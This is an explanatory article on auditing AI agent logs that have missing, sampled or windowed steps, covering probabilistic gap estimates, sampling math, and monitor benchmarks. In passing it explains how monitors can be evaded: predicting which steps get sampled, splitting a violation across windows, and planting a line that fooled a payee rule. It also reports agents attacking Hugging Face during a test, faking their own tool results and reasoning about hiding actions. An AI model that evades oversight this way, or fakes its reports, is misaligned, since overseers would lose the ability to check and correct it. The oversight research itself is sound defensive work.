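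The calculation is short enough to do by hand when there is only one internal state. Suppose that in each unseen step the document agent reads a confidential file with probability 0.1, sends something outside the firm with probability 0.2, and does anything else with probability 0.7. The automaton then moves from "nothing read" to "confidential file read" with probability 0.1, and from "confidential file read" to "violated" with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays where it is.

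| Unseen steps | Nothing read | Confidential file read | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.217 | 0.054 |

In the last row, for example, 0.217 is 0.810 × 0.1 + 0.170 × 0.8.

If the next visible step is an external send, the whole 0.217 moves to "violated", and the probability of a violation becomes 0.217 + 0.054 = 0.271. A monitor that skips the gap would report no violation. The 0.271 is also the probability that at least one of the three unseen steps was a confidential read, 1 − 0.9³. Routine steps between the gap and the email make no difference in this model because they are equally likely in all three automaton states, so the result also applies to the running example, where steps 61 to 63 are missing and the email is at step 77.

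A richer model could use those steps as evidence. If summaries were three times as common after a confidential read as before one, and nothing else changed, the summary at step 70 would raise the probability from 0.271 to 0.527.

The estimate can help a reviewer choose which undecided episodes to open first, but over a long gap it depends almost entirely on the model. After 20 unseen steps, the same assumptions give a probability of 0.768 that the agent has already broken the policy, even though nobody has seen it do anything wrong.

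*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to rules that no finite automaton can represent, such as requiring that every item added to a stack is later removed. The paper proves that one version of its method gives the same probabilities as the standard calculation for hidden Markov models. These more expressive rules are harder to monitor because each gap multiplies the number of possibilities the monitor has to store.

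One of their examples shows how easily a monitor can become overconfident. A missing message was either *x*, with probability 0.7, or *y*, with probability 0.3. The protocol allows the next visible message only after *x*. The missing message could still have been *y*, in which case the visible message broke the protocol. A monitor that considers only compliant explanations will rule out *y* and miss such violations.

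### How the estimates performed

Stoller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Mars rover that receives commands from Earth. The rule required every command to succeed eventually, with no failure reported beforehand. They generated 200 traces with an average of 587 events, and about half of the traces contained violations. They replaced 47% of the events with gaps. After learning the model's probabilities from half of the traces, they used the other half to compare the estimated probabilities with how often the rule held. The average difference was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135 when they ignored the gaps.

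This shows that the probabilities were close to the actual frequencies for groups of similar cases. It is weaker evidence that the method can tell a safe run from an unsafe one, since giving every run the overall average would also score well on this measure. The test conditions were also favourable, because the same simulator produced the training and test traces, the monitor was given the exact length of each gap, and the researchers used the complete traces to identify which command each missing event belonged to. They acknowledge that a real monitor could not generally do this.

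The results were much less reassuring on real code. In *Adaptive Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2012) monitored part of Btrfs, a Linux kernel file system, for a rule that a program must hold a lock before it uses certain data. They trained a model with three internal states on 1,000 traces. During the tests, a biased coin flip decided whether to monitor each run of a function. The monitor raised an alarm when its estimated probability of a violation exceeded 0.8. The researchers also tried using the processor's debugging hardware to continuously follow the objects that seemed closest to a violation.

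| Chance of monitoring each function run | Planted error detected | Detected with hardware supervision | False alarms on error-free code, without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 50.1% | 30.3 |
| 75% | 31.2% | 79.4% | 47 |
| 85% | 34.1% | 85.1% | 5,502 |

Even with 85% of function runs monitored, estimation alone detected about a third of the planted errors. Extra observation helped far more than better guesses about the gaps. The jump in false alarms is strange because more monitoring should make the estimates more accurate. The researchers had not yet found the cause. Their results are a reason not to trust a probability from such a model merely because the formula is correct.

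Computing overhead was another obstacle for kernel code. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) reports that the exact calculation often had more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves. The researchers later reduced this by preparing approximate results in advance or tracking a random sample of possible states. The overhead should matter less for agents, since a tool call usually takes far longer than a memory access in the kernel.

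### How the assumptions change the answer

The estimate of 0.271 depends on the assumed behaviour of the agent and on the reasons why steps went missing. Changing one assumption at a time, with the same three-step gap followed by an external send, gives very different results:

| Assumption | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.271 |
| The agent reads confidential files in 1% of steps instead of 10% | 0.030 |
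| After a confidential read, it sends externally in 2% of steps instead of 20% | 0.036 |
| After a confidential read, it never sends externally | 0 |
| The log loses half of all confidential reads but only 5% of other steps | 0.894 |
| The log never loses a confidential read | 0 |

The agent in the third row mostly obeys the policy, so an external email is evidence that it has not read a confidential file, and the estimate falls. This is reasonable if the agent is that careful. But a model trained only on compliant episodes may learn that external sends never follow confidential reads, as in the fourth row. It would then treat every external email as proof that the gap was harmless. To prevent this, the training data has to include violations, or the person building the model has to assign them some probability by judgement.

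The last two rows concern the reasons for the gap. The formula for unseen steps uses the same event probabilities as the one for visible steps, so it assumes that steps go missing for reasons unrelated to what happened in them. The coin flips in the Btrfs test met this condition by design, but agent logs may not. A privacy filter might remove the records of confidential files, in which case a gap is evidence of a confidential read. A logger might also drop steps when it is busy, which may be when the agent is opening many files.

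The chance that a step is missing can safely depend on what is already in the record. For example, a monitor can watch an agent more closely after a suspicious visible step, because the calculation already accounts for that step. The problem arises when the chance that a step is missing depends on that step's own content.

If the loss rates are known, the monitor can correct for them by multiplying the probability of each possible event by the chance that the log would lose it. In the fifth row, a confidential read has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and all other steps together have a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Each missing step is therefore a confidential read with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.53. No fixed correction works if the party under audit can choose which steps to hide. The set-based method needs no correction, because it makes no assumption about why steps are missing.

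### What agents would require

None of these tests involved a language-model agent. Ancona and colleagues mention no such application in their review of earlier work on monitoring with gaps, but the review is short and someone may have tried it. Their own implementation is a proof of concept, and they list experiments in real-world settings as future work.

The set-based method would be fairly easy to transfer. Systems such as ContrAgent already turn rules about tool calls into automata, so a firm would mainly need logs that mark where steps are missing. It would also have to decide what a single step can do, because one shell command can both read a confidential file and upload it. An unseen shell command could therefore take the automaton straight from "nothing read" to "violated".

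For the probabilistic method, the firm would also need to estimate how often the agent takes each type of step, how this changes during an episode, and how long the gaps are. It could estimate these from complete traces of the same agent doing similar work, but the estimates might no longer hold after a change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. A probabilistic model with a few internal states may also be too simple, since an agent can act on something it read hundreds of steps earlier if the text is still in its context.

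The hardest figure to estimate is how often the agent sends something externally after reading confidential material. If one episode in 10,000 violates the policy, 30,000 complete traces would contain only about three examples. The firm could provoke more violations by attacking the agent in tests, but that would measure the rate under attack rather than during ordinary work.

The firm would also have to measure how often its log loses each type of step. Bartocci and colleagues measured gap lengths by recording every event during training runs and noting which ones normal monitoring would have missed. A firm could keep a complete log alongside its usual one for a trial period and compare the two. It would have to count confidential reads separately from other file reads, because the usual log could lose only 5% of all steps but half of the confidential reads, which matter most.

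## Inspecting a sample of the steps in one episode

Even when a log is complete, reading all of it may be impractical, so a reviewer reads some steps and skips the rest. The skipped steps are gaps like those in a damaged log, except that the reviewer decides where they fall. If the reviewer picks steps at random, the choice can't depend on what the steps contain, so the reviewer can calculate, without a model of the agent's behaviour, how likely the sample is to miss a violation.

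### The chance of missing a violation

It is easiest to start with a policy that a single step can break. Suppose the firm forbids the document agent from deleting files, and *K* of the episode's *N* steps are deletions. The reviewer draws *n* different steps at random and recognises every deletion among them. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, there are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(*N* − *K*, *n*) of them contain no deletion. The chance of missing every deletion is therefore

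C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

With one deletion, the probability that the sample misses it is 1 − *n*/*N*, the share of steps that the reviewer doesn't read. A sample of 20 steps from 200 misses it 90% of the time. With five deletions, the sample misses them all only if all five are among the 180 unread steps, which has probability 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196, or about 59%.

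| Violating steps among 200 | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 190 |
| 2 | 81% | 155 |
| 5 | 59% | 90 |
| 10 | 34% | 51 |
| 20 | 11% | 27 |

Small samples are therefore good at finding things an agent does often. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes ways for customers to check the fine-tuning and running of AI models they can't inspect, gives the example of a computation with 1,000 blocks, 100 of them corrupted. Checking 1% of the blocks finds a corrupted one about 65% of the time. If only one block were corrupted, the same check would find it 1% of the time.

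The formula also requires that nobody can change the steps after learning which ones the reviewer will read. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which uses random checks to audit outsourced fine-tuning, has the provider seal a cryptographic fingerprint of each step before anyone draws the sample. An agent's log needs similar protection, and the agent must not be able to predict the sample during the episode. If it knows that the reviewer reads only every tenth step, it can delete a file at step 63 without the reviewer reading that step.

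### From a clean sample to a probability

The reviewer wants to know how likely this episode is to be unsafe, which depends on both the miss chance and how common unsafe episodes are.

Suppose that 2% of episodes contain exactly one violating step and the others contain none. Of 10,000 episodes, 200 are unsafe, and a 10% sample comes back clean for 180 of these. It also comes back clean for all 9,800 safe episodes. The probability that an episode with a clean sample is unsafe is therefore 180/9,980, or about 1.8%. More generally, with a starting probability *p* and a miss chance *m*, Bayes' rule gives

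*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If the reviewer reads half the steps and finds nothing unsafe, the probability that the episode is unsafe falls to 1.0%. To lower it to 0.1%, the reviewer has to read 191 of the 200 steps and find nothing unsafe. After a clean 10% sample, the probability depends almost entirely on the share of episodes assumed to be unsafe before the review. If that share were 20%, the probability would be 18%.

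The reviewer rarely knows how many violating steps an unsafe episode would contain. Suppose that half of the 200 unsafe episodes have one deletion each and the other half have 20. The sample is clean for about 90 of the first group and 11 of the second, so the probability that an episode with a clean sample is unsafe is 1.0%. A clean sample therefore rules out most of the episodes with repeated deletions but very few of those with only one.

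### When a violation takes two steps

The firm's rule about confidential files is harder to check by sampling, because the reviewer needs to see both the read at step 62 and the email at step 77. A random sample of 20 steps contains both with probability 20/200 × 19/199, or about 1%. A 50% chance of seeing both requires sampling 142 of the 200 steps. If a violation takes three particular steps, a sample of 20 contains all of them with probability below 0.1%.

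Reading consecutive steps improves the chance of seeing both events if they are close together. A 20-step window can start at any of 181 positions, and the five that start at steps 58 to 62 contain both events, so the chance is 5/181, or about 3%. The gap is wider with 50 steps, where the chance is 23% for a window and 6% for a random sample. But a 20-step window cannot contain two events that are 20 or more steps apart.

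A random window is also more likely than a random sample of the same size to miss a short run of similar actions. If the agent deletes five files in a row in the middle of the episode, a window of 20 steps includes at least one deletion 13% of the time, compared with 41% for a random sample of 20 steps. Windows also cover the ends of an episode less often than the middle. Step 100 lies in 20 of the 181 possible windows, but step 1 lies in only one.

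The reviewer can do better by following up on what the sample contains. Suppose the reviewer searches the earlier log for confidential reads whenever the sample includes an external email. The sample then only has to include step 77, which it does 10% of the time. If the reviewer also searches the later log for external emails whenever the sample includes a confidential read, the chance of finding both steps rises to 19%.

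If the log records file labels and recipients, a program can do these searches by running the policy automaton over all 200 steps, and the firm has no reason to sample. Sampling makes sense when each check requires judgement that takes a lot of work, such as deciding whether an email reveals something from a confidential file.

### Monitors that overlook what they read

So far the reviewer has recognised every violation in the steps they read. A real monitor has a sensitivity *s*, the probability that it flags a violation in the material it reads. With one violating step, the monitor reads that step with probability *n*/*N* and then flags it with probability *s*, so the miss chance becomes

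1 − *s* × *n*/*N*.

If *s* is 0.6, the monitor misses the violation 94% of the time when it reads a sample of 20 steps, and 40% of the time when it reads all 200. If it reads every step and flags nothing, the probability of a violation falls only from 2% to 0.8%. Lowering that probability to 0.1% would require a sensitivity of at least 95%, even if the monitor read every step.

Simple monitors can fall well short of that. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested several on 72 agent traces, 38 of which contained violations. A keyword search detected 17 of the 38. A language model that judged each step without context detected 20, and one given a three-step window of context detected 22. With so few traces, the true detection rate for the last monitor could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. The test also measured whether warnings came in time, and *SafetyDrift* attributes some of the keyword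 search's misses to late flags, so monitors that read a finished log might do better.

False alarms also reduce the value of a clean verdict. The language model with context flagged 16 of the 34 safe traces. If *f* is the share of safe episodes that a monitor flags, the *m* in Bayes' rule becomes (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.8 for this model. A clean verdict on a whole trace would lower the probability of a violation from 2% to 1.6%. A perfect reviewer could achieve the same reduction by reading a random fifth of the steps.

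More checks can make up for low sensitivity if violations are common. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing companies that run language models for customers, gives the example of a check that recognises 1% of dishonest responses and never raises a false alarm. If the company cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. But an episode with one violating step offers only one opportunity to detect a violation. Reading that step again helps only if the monitor's errors vary between readings, so repeating a keyword search that missed the step won't help.

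### Choosing which steps to read

If a violation is equally likely to occur at any of the 200 steps, every choice of 20 steps has the same 90% chance of missing it. Directed inspection finds more violations than random sampling only when the reviewer knows something about where they tend to occur.

The type of action is often the best guide to which steps to inspect. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data has to do so through the inputs, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests that customers worried about this check the input block of each training step. These blocks are a small fraction of the total, but checking them catches most such attacks with near certainty. Similarly, the firm could inspect only the document agent's file reads and outgoing emails. If there are 30 of these and the agent has no other way to open a file or send anything, those 30 steps are enough for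 a verdict.

Another option is to score every step with a monitor that uses little compute and pass the most suspicious steps to a better monitor. If the violating step is among the 20 highest-scoring steps in 70% of unsafe episodes, a perfect reviewer who reads those 20 steps misses 30% of violations instead of 90%. Finding no violation then lowers the probability that the episode is unsafe from 2% to 0.6%.

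*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on the benchmark OpenAgentSafety. A set of rules, called a gate, selected the actions for a language model to audit. Auditing every action detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 11.8% of safe ones. With a tuned gate, the system detected 72.8% and falsely flagged 5.9%, with about 71% fewer audit calls. If each unsafe run had depended on one action, auditing the same number of actions at random would have detected about 24% of unsafe runs.

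The researchers also examined ten unsafe runs that only the full audit detected. In five, the gate had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. The skipped actions included a software upgrade, two browser clicks and a final report that none of the rules covered. In the other five, the model had audited the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or raised too few suspicions to flag the run. Better rules would help with the first group, but the second needs a more sensitive monitor. An untuned version of the gate detected substantially fewer unsafe runs, so a firm with different tools should expect to tune it again.

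### Placing a limited number of checks

A reviewer who picks the most suspicious steps may end up with several that contain the same information. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses checks as a set, using a method from manufacturing, where engineers choose which stations on a production line get sensors so that they can trace a defect to its source.

The method first divides a run into stages, such as retrieving information, analysing it and writing the answer. It then models how errors spread:

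*x*ₖ = *F*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *B*ₖ*u*ₖ + *H*ₖ*z*ₖ + *w*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *C*ₖ*x*ₖ + *v*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the hidden condition of the run at stage *k*, *u*ₖ is the stage's input, and *z*ₖ is a fault introduced at that stage. The measurement *y*ₖ is a set of numbers computed from the stage's visible output, and *w*ₖ and *v*ₖ are random noise. The matrix *F*ₖ determines how much of an earlier error carries over. After fitting the model to fault-free runs, the researchers can calculate how a fault at one stage would show up in the outputs of later stages.

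With a budget of *b* checks, the method picks the set *S* of at most *b* stages that maximises

log det(Σ *I*ₗ + *ηI*).

The sum covers the stages *l* in *S*. The matrix *I*ₗ measures how much the output of stage *l* reveals about each possible fault, *I* is the identity matrix, and *η* is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant is large only if the chosen outputs together distinguish the possible faults.

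Suppose, for example, that a run can fail through a search error or a coding error, and that the coder's output and the final answer each reveal only the sum of these errors. Checking both outputs gives a determinant of essentially zero, because measuring the sum twice can't separate the errors. Checking the search result instead of the coder's output raises the determinant to 1, assuming that the search result reveals the search error alone and that each output is equally informative.

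Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 94 runs of Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs several specialists, and on 164 tool-using runs from the BFCL benchmark. On Magentic-One, checking 10% of the stages located faults as accurately as checking all of them, but BFCL needed broader coverage. More observation did not always help, since hiding the outputs of either of two agents in a third dataset improved accuracy.

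Checking every stage identified the faulty one in only 39% of failed runs, compared with 14% for random guessing, so the Magentic-One result is less impressive than it sounds. The test also measured how well the method locates a fault in a run known to have failed, whereas a safety reviewer first has to find out whether anything went wrong. A policy violation may not look like a fault, since the document agent's email at step 77, for example, could be competently done.

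### Giving every step a chance

Directed inspection finds more violations but makes it harder to estimate how many remain. Suppose a reviewer reads the 20 highest-scoring steps of a 200-step episode and finds two violations. The other 180 steps had no chance of being selected, so the reviewer can only guess how many violations they contain from how well the score has worked elsewhere.

A reviewer can estimate the total number of violations in an episode correctly on average by giving every step a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a step had probability *π* of selection, a violation found there counts as 1/*π* violations. The reviewer finds that violation with probability *π*, so it adds *π* × 1/*π* = 1 to the estimate on average. If a monitor checks the selected steps and catches each violation with known probability *s* (its sensitivity), each violation it catches counts as 1/(*πs*),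 provided that it raises no false alarms.

For example, the reviewer could read the ten highest-scoring steps and ten random steps from the other 190. A violation in the first group counts once, and one in the second counts 19 times because each of those steps had a 1 in 19 chance of being selected. Two violations in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 21, even though the true number might be three. If the ten random steps were all clean, the estimate would be two, but if the 190 steps contained one violation, the reviewer would have had only about a 5% chance of finding it. The method avoids systematic error, but small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty.

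*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether staff at AI companies understand research done by AI systems. Auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but would choose some cases at random or in fixed proportions across departments to track trends. Seventeen random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, but only a 29% chance if it is 2%. Auditors who expect few failures therefore have more reason to look where they suspect them.

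Sometimes the record contains almost no examples of a situation that the agent often faces. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes using a limited budget for extra test runs that lead the agent into such situations, then combining those runs with the ordinary logs. The combined data helps estimate how the agent generally behaves, but it can't show what happened during an unread step of a past episode.

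### How METR read the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. People read only selected passages, mostly ones the model had picked out and some chosen at random.

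The investigators had started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check the set's coverage, METR drew 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in the set. OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained only roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

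OpenAI then provided a broader set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them and believed it had found the responsible agent for another six. It concluded that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

The model's early search for deception covered every transcript in the set but had low sensitivity to one behaviour, and missed that some agents had faked the results of their own tool calls. The investigators discovered this during follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which found at least 96 successful cases.

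METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents had reasoned about hiding their actions from people, but METR warned that it "cannot rule out the existence of significantly stronger or clearer examples", especially if there were only a few. METR also said that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

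To estimate the probability that a behaviour is absent when a search finds nothing, investigators would need to know how often the search detects that behaviour when it is present. They could estimate this by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. The estimate would be too high if the planted examples were easier to recognise than real deception.

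## Violations assembled from steps that look harmless alone

A monitor that reads an episode in separate batches can miss a violation even if it skips no steps, because whether the agent violated a policy may depend on steps in different batches.

### Twenty clean windows

Suppose a monitor reads the document agent's 200 steps in windows of 10 and keeps no information between windows. The confidential read at step 62 falls in the window covering steps 61 to 70, and the external email at step 77 falls in the next one. Each window complies with the policy on its own, so the monitor passes all twenty even though the episode as a whole broke the policy.

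In effect, the monitor has checked a weaker rule that forbids an external send only if it follows a confidential read in the same window. A more sensitive monitor would return the same verdicts, since neither window breaks that rule. Overlapping windows help a little. If the monitor reads 16 steps at a time and advances by one step, one of its windows runs from step 62 to step 77. But the agent could have waited until step 178 to send the email. Only a window as long as the episode covers every possible gap between the read and the send.

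Starting afresh means returning the policy automaton to "nothing read" at each boundary. That is correct at step 1 and wrong at step 71.

### What a monitor has to remember

Which earlier steps matter depends on the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a workflow can break a policy even though each step passes its own check. The paper's examples, mostly from insurance, are invented, and it reports no experiments.

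| Policy | What happens | What the monitor must keep |
|---|---|---|
| At most $100 per purchase and $250 per day | The agent makes three purchases of $90 | The day's total |
| Refer applicants with past losses above $250,000 to a manager | A check passes at $210,000, then another claim adds $75,000 | The updated total, so that it can repeat the check |
| Escalate applications with three or more material exceptions | One step finds four exceptions, and three later steps each remove one | The original four exceptions |
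| A person must review flagged applications | Successive summaries drop four of the five facts that matter | The original application |

In the third case, no single removal causes the violation by itself. The count falls below three at the second removal, whichever one that is. If the workflow deletes the exceptions it removes, a later checker can't recover the original count.

A running total also has to belong to the right person or account. If a purchasing agent uses two accounts that the log treats as unrelated, the monitor may compute two totals that are each under the limit even though their sum exceeds it.

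### Replaying recorded attacks against temporal rules

The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues checked against recorded runs all require an approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. The rule for deletions is

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*)).

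Here □ means "at every step" and ⧫ means "at some earlier point". A monitor for this rule has to store past approvals. Losing that history can cause false alarms as well as missed violations. For example, a monitor that restarted with no history between an approval and the deletion it covers would wrongly flag the deletion.

AgentDojo contains about 36,700 recorded runs of banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The main results use the runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacker achieved its goal in 1,931 of the 6,680 runs under attack. STAC contains 483 attack chains, each a series of ordinary-looking tool calls followed by a harmful one.

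| When a rule first fired | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful step | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| Only at that step | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

The timing differs mainly because STAC's designers put the harm in the last step and made the earlier steps look harmless, so there is little for a rule to detect before the end. The low share of early warnings is therefore weak evidence about how early a monitor could detect other attacks. The paper's headline detection rate for STAC, 71.8%, is slightly below the 73.3% in the first two rows because it counts only chains in which a rule fired at the final step.

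The rules also fired on 29.3% of benign runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%, from only 123 runs). None of the AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so every action of a risky type triggered a rule, and a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of benign runs, because both attackers and users ask the agent to move money. The user's ordinary task may therefore have triggered some of the early warnings in the table.

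On R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled agent records, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what a text contains, such as private information or bad advice, and rules about types of action can't detect that.

A better log format alone would not supply the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC has more user messages, but only 0.6% of its chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose instructions tell the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an approval before such a change. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show whether the rules would separate attacks from ordinary work.

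Because the attack records also lack real timestamps, the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one log, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This test shows that the rule works as written, but not how often it would help in practice.

### A rule that used the history it had

Access to some history improved the results. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked run. The payment looks ordinary in both cases, so a monitor has to compare it with the earlier lookup.

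A rule that flags any unapproved payment flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of benign runs. A narrower rule that flags only payments to payees absent from earlier account data flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the benign runs. That comparison includes only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms.

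The narrower rule works only if the monitor's memory is trustworthy. The researchers planted a single line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, which stopped the rule from flagging 94.0% of the runs it had flagged before. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before, with no extra false alarms. This protection would fail if an attacker could tamper with the lookup tool.

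The original and repaired rules gave the same verdicts on clean traces, so a firm that tested only on ordinary work would not have found the weakness.

### Finding the risky steps when nobody is attacking

Harmless-looking steps can also add up to harm by accident. An agent may skip checking the recipient's address early on and much later send private notes to the wrong person. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 traces, averaging 24 steps, in which the instructions were benign and nobody had tampered with the tools. Of these, 430 contain safety failures.

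Most of the traces are synthetic. A language model wrote safe traces and then altered one to three points in some of them, such as a tool call or a report to the user. Three people reviewed each trace, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted.

The task was to identify whether each trace was unsafe, which steps were risky, and which of twelve types of failure each risky step involved. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 on the 536 fully synthetic traces. F1 falls when a model misses something or raises a false alarm.

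| Reader | Is the trace unsafe? | Which steps are risky? | Which steps, and what type of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained on the guidelines | 91.0 | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 52.3 | 33.6 |

The scores for locating steps are generous because an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. In a trace of 24 steps, one guess can cover seven steps, or nearly a third of the trace. Giving the models more room to reason improved their scores only slightly, if at all. Newer models may do better, but the people's scores show that the traces contain enough information to locate most of the risky steps.

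The models did worse when they had only the beginning of a trace. Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe trace just after its first risky action and mixed these prefixes with an equal number of safe ones. The best score for detecting unsafe behaviour was 64.4, and most models tended to classify unsafe prefixes as safe. The full traces contained a higher proportion of unsafe cases, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a monitor that takes notes for the next window may leave out important steps, because it has to recognise them before it has seen their consequences.

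### Carrying the policy's state

If the firm knows its policy in advance, the monitor can pass on the state of the policy automaton instead of notes. Each window then contributes a small table of what it does to each possible starting state:

| State before the window | State after steps 61–70 | State after steps 71–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Confidential file read | Nothing read |
| Confidential file read | Confidential file read | Violated |
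| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The document agent starts in "nothing read". The first of these windows moves it to "confidential file read", and the second moves it from there to "violated". The other 18 windows leave the state unchanged. Separate monitors could read all 20 windows at the same time and each return a table, which a program would then apply in order. If the monitors label every step correctly, this gives the same verdict as one pass over the whole trace.

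This method stores only one of three states for the document agent, a total for the spending limit, and a list of known payees for the payee rule. It discards everything else, so if the firm bans deletions next month, the stored states won't show which past episodes would have broken the ban. The method also requires a policy that a program can apply to labelled steps, and no small automaton can decide whether an email paraphrases a confidential report.

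Kekatos and colleagues ran the closest test of this approach, although their monitors read each log from start to finish instead of in windows. Four monitoring programs, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 STAC chains at the final step. This suggests that carrying the state correctly is the easy part. Labelling was less reliable, with the keyword rules assigning the right type to 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names. An early version searched for "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

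### Running summaries

A language model can instead summarise each window and read that summary before starting the next. This works with policies that no automaton can express, but the model may drop a detail before its importance is clear. After step 70, it might write that the agent had read and condensed several background files. That would be accurate, but without the word "confidential", the email at step 77 would look permissible.

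Repeated summarising makes this worse. In the last of the four cases from Kurady and colleagues, an application reaches the first step with five facts that call for a manager's attention. One is a large past loss still under investigation. A later summary keeps the amount but drops "under investigation". Each summary is faithful to the one before it, and a checker that compares neighbouring summaries finds nothing wrong. But the reviewer receives only one of the five facts and approves the application. Kurady and colleagues cite research by Lee and others in which the share of facts that set the context fell from 25% to 9% after a single compression.

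*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with MAGE, a monitor that keeps a fixed-size written memory and updates it step by step. On LongSafety, a benchmark for safety in long contexts, MAGE's safety rate fell from about 78% to 55% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words. The researchers suggest that later updates may overwrite weak early clues. They developed a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing, but their explanation fits how a fixed-size memory works.

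### Compressing the whole trace

TRACE waits for the complete trace before deciding what to keep. One language model, the compressor, reads the whole trace and produces 16 vectors, lists of numbers that it has learned to fill with information relevant to safety. A second model, the reader, receives the full trace followed by these vectors and judges whether the trace is unsafe. It needs the full trace because compression loses details. On LongSafety, TRACE's safety rate fell only from about 79% to 76%.

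On three agent safety benchmarks, TRACE was more accurate than every alternative with each of the four underlying models. The size of its lead varied. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 93.4% on R-Judge, compared with 92.6% for MAGE and 92.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On ASSEBench, the figures were 91.6%, 83.1% and 80.2%.

Removing the vectors cut accuracy on R-Judge to 47.9%, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that the compressed information is critical. But training changes only the compressor and the reader's last layer, so removing the vectors leaves almost nothing that was trained for the task. The drop may therefore exaggerate how much compression adds, and the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is fairer.

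TRACE does not solve the window problem, because both models need the whole trace at once. Hong and colleagues leave for future work a version that compresses a trace as it arrives. The vectors are also unreadable to people, so an auditor could not check whether they record that the file at step 62 was confidential.

### Ledgers that serve later policies

A ledger is a readable record of what an agent did, written before anyone knows which policy it will be checked against. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one language model turned each trace into a ledger without judging whether the agent had behaved well. A second model then received the ledger and a policy, but not the trace. The best version of the ledger was a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens.

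The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a violating trace gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. They used 900 traces from three benchmarks and eight sets of policies. On four of the sets, reading the ledger was significantly more accurate than having the same model reread the trace, and the other four showed no clear difference.

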